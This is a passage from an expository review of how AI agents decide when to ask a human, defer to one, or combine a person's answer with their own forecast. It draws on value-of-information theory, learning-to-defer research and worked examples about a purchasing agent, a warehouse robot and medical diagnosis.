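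Progress of this kind would help the purchasing agent recognize product C and go to the archive. It would not help the agent tell products A and B apart, because even perfect estimates would give both 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. The manager's past forecasts would quickly show the difference, since they would come true in about nine months out of ten for product A and five out of ten for product B. But an agent that asks only when its uncertainty is epistemic would never ask her about product A, so it would never collect those forecasts.

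## What should an agent weigh before asking, and can it learn this?

Even if the agent knows that the manager can predict demand for product A, it has to decide whether her knowledge is worth an interruption. That depends on what a wrong order costs and what her time is worth.

### The value of asking

Decision theorists worked out how to weigh these things in the 1960s. The value of asking is the loss the agent should expect if it acts on its inputs alone, minus the loss it should expect if it hears the answer first:

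V = min_a E[L(a, Y) | x] − E[ min_a E[L(a, Y) | x, answer] ]

L(a, Y) is the loss from taking action a when the outcome is Y. In the first term, the agent picks the action with the lowest expected loss given its records. In the second, it picks the best action for each answer it might hear, then averages the expected loss over the answers. If asking adds a loss of c, the agent should ask when V is greater than c. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to language-model agents in *Value of Information* and credit the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966).

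The human-resolvable part of the agent's uncertainty is a special case of V. For product A, V is 0.16 under squared error and 0.53 bits under logarithmic loss. But a company values accurate forecasts because they improve its decisions. Suppose the agent must decide whether to order extra stock of product A, and a wrong decision either way costs 1. Without the manager's answer the agent is wrong half the time, and with it one time in ten, so asking is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

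Now take a fourth product, D. The agent gives high demand a probability of 0.03, and the manager knows for certain whether demand will be high. Running out costs 50, because a large customer would leave, while an unneeded order costs 1. If the agent never orders, its expected cost is 0.03 × 50 = 1.5. If it always orders, its expected cost is 0.97 × 1 = 0.97, so ordering is its best choice without asking. With the manager's answer the cost is zero, so asking is worth 0.97.

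Ranking the two products by entropy reverses the order, with A at 1 bit and D at 0.19 bits. If each question carries a penalty of 0.5, the agent should ask about D but not A. An agent that asks only when entropy exceeds a threshold between 0.19 and 1 bit would ask about A instead.

| Rule | Cost for A | Cost for D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.47 |
| Always ask | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
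| Ask if entropy is above 0.5 bits | 0.60 | 0.97 | 1.57 |
| Ask if the value exceeds 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The entropy threshold leads to a higher loss than never asking. Adjusting the threshold can't reduce the loss below 1.10, because any threshold low enough to include D also includes A.

For product D, asking is most valuable when the agent is about 98% sure that demand will be low. At that point the costs of ordering and not ordering are equal, and a perfectly informed answer is worth 0.98. Raising the probability of high demand from 2% to 50% would increase the entropy from 0.14 bits to 1 bit but reduce the value of asking to 0.5, because ordering without asking would be right more often.

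An answer can also be very informative but worth nothing, because it doesn't change what the agent does. Suppose that running out of product A cost 50 too. The manager's answer would remove 64% of the variance, but the agent would order without asking. Even if she said that the client had not signed, high demand would still have a probability of 0.1, and going without stock would cost 5 on average, so the agent would order anyway.

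The exception is an answer that does something besides inform. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) includes authorization in its calculation because a reply can give the agent permission it lacked. If an order exceeds the agent's spending limit, the manager's "yes" is worth having even if she knows nothing about demand.

The person's reliability matters more when mistakes are expensive. Suppose the manager is wrong about product D with probability e, whether demand is high or low. Asking her would then be worth 0.97 − 2.47e. At an error rate of 20%, that is 0.48, just under the cost of the question. Above about 39%, the agent should order the product regardless of her answer.

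### Where the numbers come from

The agent's own uncertainty gives it only the probabilities of the outcomes. To calculate V, it also needs to know how bad each mistake would be, what answers the person might give and what each answer implies.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces *Ask2Decide*, a benchmark in which an agent gets incomplete records and can question an operator who has the missing facts. The decision is an optimization problem, so a solver can calculate each missing fact's regret, the loss from planning without it. The benchmark can therefore score whether a question was worth asking without relying on anyone's opinion. An agent at work cannot calculate regret this way because it does not have the missing facts.

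Dong and colleagues have the language model estimate the missing numbers. It assigns probabilities to what the user might want, simulates the user's replies to each candidate question, and re-estimates the probabilities given each reply. In a guessing game, a correct animal was worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. Across four kinds of task and various penalties, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, without any tuning.

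That is good evidence for weighing the stakes, but weaker evidence that a language model can judge what people know, because the tasks mostly involve questions the person can be expected to answer, such as their own flight preferences. If a simulated manager always knew the result of the permit lottery, a question about product B would look as valuable as one about product A.

The method also looks only one question ahead, which can make useful questions appear worthless. In the earlier example of the two depots, suppose the agent doesn't know which depot has run out or where the client will go. A warehouse clerk knows the first and the manager knows the second. Neither answer helps without the other, so the method assigns each question a value of zero and the agent asks neither, although asking both would remove every error.

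### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

Instead of guessing what people know, an agent can learn it from their past answers. Researchers have mostly studied this for deferral, in which the agent hands the decision on a case to a person instead of asking them for a fact. The next section discusses how to combine the human's answer with the agent's own prediction.

Chow's rule, from 1970, assumes that handing over a case always adds the same loss c, and it needs no record of anyone's answers. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule as handing over when the program's expected loss given x is at least c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of c = 0.2 for yes-or-no predictions where both kinds of error are equally bad. The program then answers "yes" when the probability of "yes"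 is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and hands over everything between.

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that a program cannot rely on this threshold if it estimates its probabilities from data, because the proof requires exact probabilities. Even with exact probabilities, the threshold assumes that handing over carries the same penalty in every case. Chow's rule can account for some mistakes being worse than others, since it uses the expected loss, but it ignores what the human knows about the case at hand and so treats products A and B alike.

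Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replace the fixed cost with the human's own chance of being right. With Ŷ for the human's prediction, the best rule is to hand over when

P(Ŷ = Y | x) ≥ max_y P(Y = y | x)

The right-hand side is the chance that the best predictor from x is correct. For product A, this is 0.5 and the manager's chance of being correct is 0.9, so the agent should hand the decision over. For product B, both are 0.5, so the agent should not ask if asking has any downside. Because the comparison uses data on the manager, it can distinguish the two products, which no measure of the agent's own uncertainty could do.

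Mozannar and Sontag learn the rule from past cases that record the inputs, the outcome and the expert's prediction. They add one output, "defer", to an ordinary classifier. In every case, training rewards the classifier for putting probability on the correct outcome and, if the expert was right, on "defer" as well. With enough data, the outputs for product A would be about 0.26 for high demand, 0.26 for low and 0.47 for "defer", so the classifier would defer. For product B, all three outputs would be one third.

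Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also lets a simple classifier leave some cases to the expert. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's examples, the data contain two groups, and a linear classifier cannot fit both. The expert is always right about the larger group, partly because it has information outside x. A classifier trained alone on both groups fits neither well. If it is trained with the deferral rule, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

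In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) work out when the simpler threshold does no harm. They study small models that pass hard cases to larger ones, but the same mathematics applies when the second decider is a human. The best rule is to hand over when the second decider's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than c, the penalty for handing over. If the second decider is equally accurate on all cases, handing over helps most where the first is least confident, so a confidence threshold is enough.

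Confidence thresholds fail when the second decider is a specialist, who may do worse than the first model on some of the cases where that model is unsure. They also fail when the labels are partly random, because the first model's confidence is then low but the second decider does no better, as with product B.

These rules count every error equally, so they would give little reason to hand over product D, where the agent's guess of "low" is right 97% of the time. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives a rule for losses in general, under which the model defers when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the cost of consulting her. For product D, the difference in expected loss is 0.97, which equals the value of asking because the manager would always order correctly.

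### Why the human needs more than x

A human who saw only x could never beat the best predictor from x. Once x is fixed, nothing else connects her prediction to the outcome, so her chance of being right is

P(Ŷ = Y | x) = Σ_y P(Y = y | x) P(Ŷ = y | x)

A person's chance of predicting correctly is an average of the outcomes' probabilities, weighted by how often she predicts each one. It therefore cannot exceed the probability of the most likely outcome, which is the best predictor's chance of being right. If low demand has a probability of 0.7, the best predictor always says "low" and is right 70% of the time. Someone who says "low" in 70% of such cases and "high" in the rest is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

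She may still beat an actual model, but only until a better one replaces it. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lasting advantage has to come from Z. The theory of learning to defer assumes such an advantage, but the deferral rule depends only on x.

Nalisnick and colleagues first ask what the rule needs when Z plays no part. Let r(x) be 1 if the rule hands over case x and 0 if not, and let f_y(x) be the model's calibrated probability for outcome y. The share of wrong decisions is

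R(r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) (1 − max_y f_y(x)) + r(x) (1 − P(Ŷ = Y | x)) ]

The rule estimates how likely the human is to be right and hands over when this estimate exceeds max_y f_y(x). Suppose that the estimate is calibrated within certain groups of cases, so that it equals her average accuracy in each group. Call S* the set of cases in which she is likelier to be right than the model:

S* = { x : P(Ŷ = Y | x) > max_y f_y(x) }

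By their Theorem 4.1, the rule reaches the lowest possible R if and only if its groups determine which cases belong to S*, or σ(1_S*) ⊆ σ(Φ), where Φ assigns each case to its group. This means that no group can mix cases that should go to the human with cases that should stay with the model. The groups must also reflect how confident the model is, so Nalisnick and colleagues recommend giving the rule the model's output as well as x, which few systems do.

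For example, suppose the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of case. In 40% of cases a client has told the manager something, and she is right 95% of the time. In the others she is right 50% of the time. If the records contain a column for whether the client phoned her, a rule that uses the column can hand her the 40% of cases where she does better, and the decisions are correct 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 80% of the time. A rule that ignores the column treats all the cases as one group, in which her average accuracy is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 68%. Since that is below the model's 70%, the rule never hands her a case, and accuracy stays at 70%.

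A finer grouping cures this problem as long as the column exists. Usually it doesn't, because nobody records the manager's phone calls.

### What a rule that cannot see Z must miss

When the human's accuracy depends on Z, the ideal rule would compare P(Ŷ = Y | x, z) with the model's confidence case by case. A rule that sees only x can use no more than the average over everything she might know:

P(Ŷ = Y | x) = E[ P(Ŷ = Y | x, Z) | x ]

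The best rule available from x acts on this average (Nalisnick and colleagues, Corollary 4.2). It matches the ideal rule only if, for each x, the human is either better than the model for every z or worse for every z. If she is better for some values of z and worse for others at the same x, some excess risk remains.

In the example without the phone column, that excess is the full ten percentage points. The manager is indeed less accurate than the model on average, but an agent following the rule never consults her, even though she could improve four decisions in ten. More training data would only make the 68% estimate more certain.

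An agent that can't tell which cases the manager has news about can also hand over too much. If clients told her something in half of all cases instead of 40%, her average accuracy would be 72.5%, and the rule would hand over every case to her, although 82.5% was possible. The rule switches from never handing over to always handing over when she has news in about 44% of cases, and the loss is greatest there, at 11 percentage points.

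The corollary is a mathematical result that holds however the rule is learned. No one knows how much accuracy real systems lose this way. Nalisnick and colleagues tested their deferral results only in small simulations, and they assume that both the model and the human are calibrated, which is hard to verify.

As the human's expertise gets more detailed, the rule for when to ask her needs more detail about when she is right. Nalisnick and colleagues note that a rule that detailed might contain most of what she knows and make her unnecessary.

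### Recording answers and asking at random

To learn any of these rules, the agent first needs a record of the human's answers. For products as different as A and B, a short record is enough. The agent could ask about each product 20 times and keep asking only about those for which the manager was right at least 15 times. It would then wrongly drop product A about 1% of the time and wrongly keep product B about 2% of the time. If a question costs 0.1, the trial costs 2 for each product. The company earns this back in seven months of asking about product A, even if the agent ignored the answers during the trial, but it doesn't recover the 2 spent on product B.

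With one order a month, though, the trial takes 20 months. Small differences take far longer to detect. To measure an accuracy near 70% with a standard error of one percentage point, the agent needs about 2,100 answers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) lists several attempts to use fewer expert answers, including methods that choose which cases to send to the expert during training.

If epistemic uncertainty triggers the agent's questions, a record of only the cases where it asks would leave out product A. The agent can fill that gap by occasionally asking at random. Each question takes time, and the benefit depends on how many decisions remain.

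*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. Its program sees an expert's answer only if it pays for it, and must also learn to correct the answer, for example by subtracting a weather forecaster's constant overestimate. While the correction is still poor, the expert's answers seem not worth paying for. If the program then stops asking, it gets no more data for improving the correction, and it may give up a useful expert for good.

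Their algorithm therefore favors asking an expert whose corrected answers might still prove good. They prove that its total excess loss over T cases grows no faster than √T log(T + 1), so the excess per case shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes that the program learns the outcome of every case and that asking does not change that outcome. On four sets of test data, the method had a lower loss than seven alternatives that used the experts' answers unchanged.

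When the agent hands over a case, it should also record what it would have decided itself, which takes almost no extra work. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows that an analyst who has both the agent's and the human's predictions can work out the effect of handing over each deferred case. An analyst who has only the human's prediction has to compare cases just above the deferral threshold with cases just below it, which gives the effect near the threshold but little information about cases far from it.

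Records also go out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) points out that the standard method assumes an expert's abilities never change. If the client moves to another salesperson, an agent relying on the manager's excellent record on product A will keep asking her after she has stopped hearing about the contracts. A few random questions a year would reveal this.

None of this solves the problem in Corollary 4.2. A perfect record of the manager's answers would show that she is right 68% of the time, and the agent would still leave her out.

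### A cheap first question

The agent can learn part of Z by asking the manager, "Do you know anything about this client?" She can answer in a few seconds, and the agent can use her reply as the missing column. If she answers accurately, the agent can hand her the 40% of cases in which she has news and keep the rest, which raises accuracy from 70% to 80%.

Suppose each wrong decision carries a loss of 1, the short question a loss of 0.02 and handing over a case a loss of 0.15. The agent asks the short question every time and hands over 40% of cases, for an average loss of 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.08. The gain is 0.10, so the arrangement is only just worthwhile.

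This depends on the manager recognizing when she knows something useful. As Meehl warned, people see too many broken legs. If she also answered "yes" in half of the cases where she had heard nothing useful, accuracy would be 74%, and the average cost would rise to 0.125 for a gain of only 0.04. A more specific question, such as "Has this client told you anything about next month's order?", makes her less likely to answer from a hunch. But it also excludes whatever the designer didn't foresee, and catching such things was a good reason to consult a person.

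### Letting the person decide when to step in

The manager knows when a client has phoned, so she could instead step in on those cases without waiting for the agent to ask. But she doesn't know what is in the agent's records, so she too would be deciding with incomplete information.

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies a person who sees some features of a case and decides whether to act herself or delegate to a machine that sees other features. If she delegates, she does not review the machine's choice. In the paper's example, the features that the two can see form 16 equally likely combinations. Each combination has one correct action, and the loss is the squared distance between that action and the one taken.

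| The person sees | Machine sees 1 | Machine sees 2 | Machine sees 3 | Machine sees 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The person knows only the row, so her best choice is the row's average. Her loss is 0 in row 3 and 272 in each of the other rows. An ordinary machine chooses the average of each column. It does far worse than she does in row 3 but much better in rows 1, 2 and 4, so she delegates in those three. The average loss is 204 for the person alone, 202 for the machine alone and 54.5 for the two together.

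The machine can do better still if its designer anticipates her choice. It will never handle row 3, so the designer can leave that row out when averaging the columns. The pair's loss then falls from 54.5 to 5.3, although this machine working alone would have a loss of about 268, which is worse than the ordinary machine's. In the purchasing case, a designer who knows that the manager always takes over orders with a signed contract should train the agent only on the remaining orders.

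Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best machine for a given person is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to exist for every case, though they give fast methods for some important ones. A designer could instead release a machine, see where people use it, retrain it for those cases and repeat. This process always settles on a design, but sometimes a poor one. In simulations with simple relationships and many features, the result was close to the best possible.

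The calculation assumes that the person knows, for each kind of case she can recognize, whether she or the machine does better, which she might learn from experience. Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that people also like to keep control and may be biased for or against algorithms. The effort of stepping in also matters. In the model of human intervention in *MILE* (2025), a person steps in only for large improvements when doing so is difficult, but may step in continually when it takes no effort.

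Results from the field are mixed. The bail judges chose when to overrule the algorithm, and most did worse than it would have. In the child-protection experiment in *Better Together?*, outcomes improved when workers could see an algorithm's risk score, even though they did not investigate more children with high scores. They used information the score left out to choose better among other cases.

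A person may also fail to step in because only the agent has seen the danger. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way. The operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of such a fault. For her, the retrieval is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, an average of +49, so she would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls.

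The remedy in Tong's model is for the robot and the operator to both understand what a question means. If the robot asks only when it has detected a fault, the operator learns about the bracket from the question and stops the retrieval. A robot that also asked whenever it was mildly unsure would weaken that signal.

An agent can also announce what it is about to do, so that the person can step in. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the value of asking a question with the value of acting and letting the user correct the result. For product D, the agent could tell the manager each month that it plans not to order. Suppose that reading the notice costs her 0.05 and objecting costs 0.5. She needs to object in only 3% of months, so the average cost is 0.065, compared with 0.5 for asking every time. If she overlooked one notice in ten,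 the occasional lost customer would raise the average cost to about 0.21. Asking every time would have a lower average cost only if she missed more than about 29% of the notices.

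## Should the agent hand over the decision or use the person's answer?

The agent can hand a decision over to the manager, or it can ask her a question and use the answer to decide. If it hands over the decision, its own forecast isn't used. That loses nothing for product A, because the sales records leave demand at an even chance. For other products, the records contain useful information that the manager may not have, so handing over may lose it.

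If the agent asks the manager instead, it can still use everything in its records, but a one-word answer would leave out most of what she knows.

### When neither can decide alone

*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which deferral always wastes half of the evidence. A patient belongs to one of four classes, one for each combination of two yes-or-no facts. A program computes the first fact from the patient's vital signs, and a doctor learns the second by talking to the patient.

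| | Patient's history: no | Patient's history: yes |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs: no | Class 1 | Class 2 |
| Vital signs: yes | Class 3 | Class 4 |

The program has the row and the doctor knows the column, so each can narrow the answer to two classes and guess correctly half the time. A rule that uses the row to choose who decides is also right half the time. Even a perfect rule, which always picked a correct guess when there was one, would fail when both guesses were wrong, which happens a quarter of the time if the two guess independently. A program that has the row and gets the column from the doctor is always right. Pugnana and colleagues also simulated 4,000 noisier cases in three versions, and in all three the perfect rule did worse than combining the row and column.

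In this example, the doctor's guess would be enough if the program combined it with the patient's row. Her guess is wrong half the time, but it always names a class in the correct column. If she says "class 2" and the program has determined that the patient is in the bottom row, the answer must be class 4. A deferral rule would accept class 2.

In other cases the person's verdict conveys nothing. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that one patient in 1,000 has. A doctor and an AI program each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't, using different evidence. After one flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%, so a doctor asked whether the patient has the disease would answer "probably not" with or without a flag. If both the doctor and the program flag the patient, the probability is 83%.

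Suppose treatment makes sense only when the probability is above 50%. If the program hands over a patient without mentioning its own flag, the doctor will never treat, because her evidence alone never raises the probability above 6.5%. If the program keeps the case and asks her whether to treat, she will always say no for the same reason, so it has to ask her what she found instead.

### Learning what to do with an answer

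Pugnana and colleagues propose a method, "learning to ask", that trains three things on past cases. One is an ordinary predictor f(x), which uses only the agent's inputs. Another is an enriched predictor g(x, h), which also uses the human's answer h. The last is a selector, which decides when to ask. They prove that the best selector asks when

E[ℓ(f(x), Y) | x] − E[ℓ(g(x, h), Y) | x] > τ

Here ℓ is the loss, and the left-hand side is the previous section's value of asking, which is learned from past answers. The threshold τ is the lowest value that keeps the agent from asking in more than a set share of cases. Learning to defer is the special case in which g repeats h.

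The selector shares the main limit of deferral rules. It sees only x, so it can't tell in which months the manager has news. But its mistakes do less harm, because an unnecessary question only wastes her time, while an unnecessary handover can also replace a good forecast with a worse one.

In a simulated test with four classes, the program saw two features of each case, and a simulated expert saw two others and named the class she thought most likely. When the program asked the expert about every case, it was roughly 20% more accurate than she was alone. The version of the method that trained all three parts together beat deferral no matter how often it asked.

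The other version trained the enriched predictor first and did worse than deferral when it could ask about only a few cases, because training had made it dependent on the answers and its unaided predictor was poor. On the X-ray data described next, a small penalty for asking during training raised its accuracy by up to 16% when it could ask about one case in ten. An agent that will mostly work alone therefore needs to be trained to predict without a person's answers.

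The X-ray data consisted of about 4,400 chest images. At least three doctors had checked each image for four conditions, and the task was to determine whether the patient had none of them. When a simulated doctor answered only "healthy" or "not healthy", learning to ask did no better than deferral. When the program received the share of doctors who had reported each condition, it was up to about 5% more accurate than deferral. It beat both the doctor alone and the program alone only when it asked about at least 95% of the images.

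Bare verdicts probably bring no gain because, with two options, the program can only follow the doctor's answer, ignore it or do the opposite. Doing the opposite makes sense only if an option is less likely to be right when she names it. Otherwise, a deferral rule already chooses between following and ignoring, so combining can't beat the best deferral rule. With four classes there are more ways to use an answer, as with the doctor's wrong guess above.

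The gain from richer answers is harder to interpret. Some of it may come from having more doctors, because the shares pooled several doctors' opinions while the verdict imitated a single doctor's. The doctors also judged the same images the program had, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method uses facts from outside the inputs.

### What a one-word answer leaves out

Suppose the records for another product give high demand a probability of 0.5, and the manager's information changes that to 0.95, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.05, equally often. The agent asks her which outcome is more likely. When she says "high", the agent can't tell whether her probability is 0.95 or 0.6, so its best forecast is the average, 0.775. Her one-word answers reduce the variance by 0.076 on average, while stating her probabilities would reduce it by 0.106.

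The difference can change the decision. If an unneeded order costs 3 and a missed sale costs 1, the agent should order only when the probability of high demand is above 0.75. It therefore orders whenever she says "high". In the months when she means 0.6, ordering has an expected cost of 1.2, twice that of not ordering. If the agent had handed over the decision, she would have ordered only at 0.95. She would also have given the right answer if the agent had asked her whether to order, as long as she knew the costs.

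Nalisnick and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They treat the human's answer as a random draw from her beliefs, so a manager who gives high demand a probability of 0.6 says "high" 60% of the time. (In the example, such answers would remove only 0.045 of the variance.) Under fairly weak conditions, even the best combination of one such answer with a model's probabilities is no longer calibrated within the groups of cases that the human can distinguish. The combination can remain calibrated within the groups the model can distinguish, because it uses the model's full probabilities.

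In a simulation that tested this, the outcome depended on two features with four levels each. The model knew one feature and the human knew the other. Within the model's groups, the combined forecasts matched the observed frequencies. Within the human's groups, the forecasts were off by an average of 0.090 when the two features were related and 0.144 when they were independent.

Nalisnick and colleagues consider combination a more natural choice than deferral when the human knows a lot that the system cannot observe. They see no special problem in combining when the human has extra information, because even one label brings in some of what the model lacks. They reach this conclusion even though the error is larger for independent features, which might suggest that someone with separate information is harder to use.

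The agent could gradually learn the human's probabilities from several independent answers based on the same knowledge, but a manager who is asked five times in a row will probably just repeat herself. Asking her for a probability is quicker, although people's stated probabilities are often badly calibrated. The agent can correct for this if it keeps a record of her answers and the outcomes. For example, if demand has been high in 75% of the months when she said "90%", the agent can treat her next "90%" as 75%.

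### Counting the same evidence twice

To combine the manager's answer with its own forecast, the agent also has to know how much of her evidence it already has. A standard method uses a record of how often she says "high" before months of high and low demand. Suppose she says it before 80% of high months and 20% of low ones. Her "high" then multiplies the odds of high demand by four. If the agent's records already put those odds at 3 to 1, they become 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%.

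That is correct if, for any given outcome, her errors are unrelated to the agent's. But if she based her answer on the same sales records, the agent makes the same mistake as the radiologists and treats shared evidence as independent. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the formula goes wrong in this way even if the agent's own probabilities are perfect.

They tested the formula on a collection of skin-lesion images, with a program that saw only the image. Four other programs played the human:

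- one with the same image classifier
- one with a weaker image classifier
- one that used the image and the patient's details
- one that used only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position on the body

The researchers then varied how well calibrated the first program's probabilities were and combined them with the simulated human's answer. When the simulated human had only the patient's details, the best-calibrated program gave the best combined predictions. But when the simulated human used the same image classifier as the program, the combination was most accurate with the worst-calibrated program. An underconfident program can partly cancel the overconfidence that comes from double counting, which may explain the second result.

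Since no dermatologist took part, the experiment tests the formula and does not measure how much doctors know. The researchers also used 28,997 judgments of everyday images by 145 real people, who saw the same images as the program. In this test too, the best-calibrated program never gave the best results when combined with human judgments.

Amin and colleagues measure the overlap directly. In their model, two parties each average a number of equally reliable clues, and the overlap λ is the share of the second party's clues that the first already has. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the precisions of their estimates (one divided by the variance), the second estimate adds a precision of

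(1 − λ)² / (1/τ₂ − λ²/τ₁)

Suppose the agent and the manager each have ten clues about next month's sales, five of which they share. If each clue counts as one unit of precision, her estimate adds 3.3 units to the agent's ten. An agent that ignored the overlap would think it had 20 units instead of 13.3 and be too sure of its forecast. If she listed her clues instead of giving an estimate, the agent could discard the five duplicates and would have 15 units.

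Ignoring the overlap can also make the forecast worse. If the manager used only five clues and the agent already had all of them, an agent that treated the manager's estimate as independent would count those clues twice. Its average squared error would be 11% higher than if it had not asked.

In Amin and colleagues' own analysis, the person combines the estimates and ignores the overlap. With little overlap, even a weak program helps her. With moderate overlap, a weak program makes her decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. With high overlap, the best arrangement is always for either her or the program to decide alone. A common compromise is for the agent to hand the manager the decision together with its forecast. She then has all the evidence but may count some of it twice, so these results are a reason for caution, although they come from a mathematical model.

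### When the agent knows what its supervisor cannot see

Handing over the decision also fails when the agent has a decisive fact that the person lacks. The operator of Tong's warehouse robot, for example, would approve the dangerous retrieval because she can't see the failing bracket.

Tong describes a similar problem with software. A coding agent proposes to rewrite a company's login system and has found a hidden timing fault that the rewrite would expose. The chief executive can't read the code, so she sees only a promising improvement. But she knows how much speed she would give up for reliability, and the agent doesn't. A good decision requires knowing about both the fault and her preference.

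The agent in Tong's model can't explain why it is asking. If its supervisor doesn't know what a question means, she may have to learn how common faults are by watching what happens. Learning that way does damage, since in the warehouse example 90% of retrievals from a faulty shelf end with a dropped item or a toppled stack. An agent that can write sentences could report the fault directly. The supervisor might still doubt the report if she couldn't check it, but she would know what the agent was asking her to decide.

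### Three ways to put the question

The agent can ask the manager for a judgment ("Will demand be high?"), for a specific fact ("Has the client signed?") or for anything it may have overlooked ("Is there anything about next month that the sales records wouldn't show?").

Of these, only a verdict can use the manager's tacit knowledge, but the agent can't tell how much of the verdict comes from records it already has. Asking for a specific fact that is missing from the records carries less risk of double counting, and a colleague can check the answer. But someone has to know in advance that the fact matters, and the agent has to know what it implies. An open question can bring up a rare, decisive fact that nobody thought to ask about. It can also bring up irrelevant details, and the manager may leave out something important because she assumes the agent knows it.

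Suppose the contract predicts demand for product A correctly in 90% of months, and the manager has heard the reason for half of the exceptions, such as a fire at the client's warehouse. An agent that asks only about the contract is right 90% of the time. An agent that asks an open question and gets a complete answer is right 95% of the time, but if the manager forgets to mention the contract in one month out of five, that agent's accuracy falls to about 86%.

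Her verdict would also be right 95% of the time if she used her knowledge perfectly. If she overruled the contract on a mistaken hunch in another 10% of months, her accuracy would fall to about 86% as well. The agent could not tell the hunches from the news unless it asked for her reasons. It can avoid both problems by asking about the contract first and then asking whether she has heard anything that would change the answer. The second question adds to her work every month but is useful in only one month in twenty.

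Pugnana and colleagues' method could in principle take any of these answers, including a whole medical report. They tested it only with verdicts and with the shares of doctors reporting each condition, and they leave open how an agent should choose the form of its question.

The agent might also tell the manager what kind of uncertainty it has. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) studied how this information affects people who get advice from an AI program in *Balancing the Unknown*. Participants estimated house prices from four facts, such as the number of bedrooms and the living space. They then saw the program's price range and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured reliance by how far participants moved their estimates toward the middle of the range, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

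In the first experiment, 80 people took a short tutorial and then saw ranges whose uncertainty was labeled either "data uncertainty" (aleatoric) or "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). They relied less on wider ranges, but the label made no significant difference. Reliance seemed to fall somewhat faster under the epistemic label, though this could have been chance (p = 0.08).

In the second experiment, another 80 people saw either a range alone or a range with separate ratings for the two kinds of uncertainty. Average reliance was 0.48 without the ratings and 0.45 with them, and the difference was again not significant. Among people who saw the ratings, reliance fell from 0.88 when both kinds of uncertainty were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. The two kinds had similar effects at every level.

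These results have little bearing on how an agent should word a question. The participants were deciding how far to trust advice. Nobody asked them for a missing fact, and they had no private knowledge of the houses to offer. With 80 people in each experiment, the studies could have missed a small effect.

The tutorial explained how each kind of uncertainty could be reduced, yet people treated the two much alike, which gives some reason to doubt that a label would help the manager. If the agent told her that its uncertainty about product A was aleatoric, she would still have to work out that it lacked the contract. The agent would help her more by telling her that its forecast uses only past sales, because she could then see what is missing and avoid repeating information the agent already has.

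## How do language-model agents decide whether a person can settle the matter?

A customer tells an airline's chat agent that she wants a later flight. To change the booking, the agent needs to know her ticket number, which flights have seats, and what she means by "later". Only she can explain the last of these, but the airline's database contains the other two.

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to illustrate two mistakes. One agent asks the customer about her preference but also asks for her ticket number, which it could have looked up, and the task stalls. Another looks up the reservation and the available flights but never asks what she wants, and it books the wrong flight. A language-model agent with tools such as a database search has to work out which person or source has the missing information.

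Unlike the purchasing agent, which knew what the company wanted but lacked a fact about demand, a chat agent often doesn't know the goal. Several research groups call uncertainty about the goal aleatoric and treat it as the reason to ask. This reverses the common rule that an agent should ask only when its uncertainty is epistemic.

### Comparing interpretations instead of models

The reversal goes back to input clarification ensembling, a method Hou and colleagues proposed in 2024. In this method, a program writes several clarified versions of an ambiguous request, answers each one and measures how much the answers differ.

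Clarification ensembling uses the same arithmetic as the standard split of uncertainty but swaps the labels. The standard method counts disagreement between models as epistemic. Clarification ensembling compares several interpretations of one request and counts disagreement between them as aleatoric, because no amount of training data would show which one the user meant.

| Method | What it compares | Disagreement counts as | Remaining entropy counts as |
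|---|---|---|---|
| Standard split | Several models, same input | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| Input clarification ensembling | Several interpretations of the input | Aleatoric | Epistemic |

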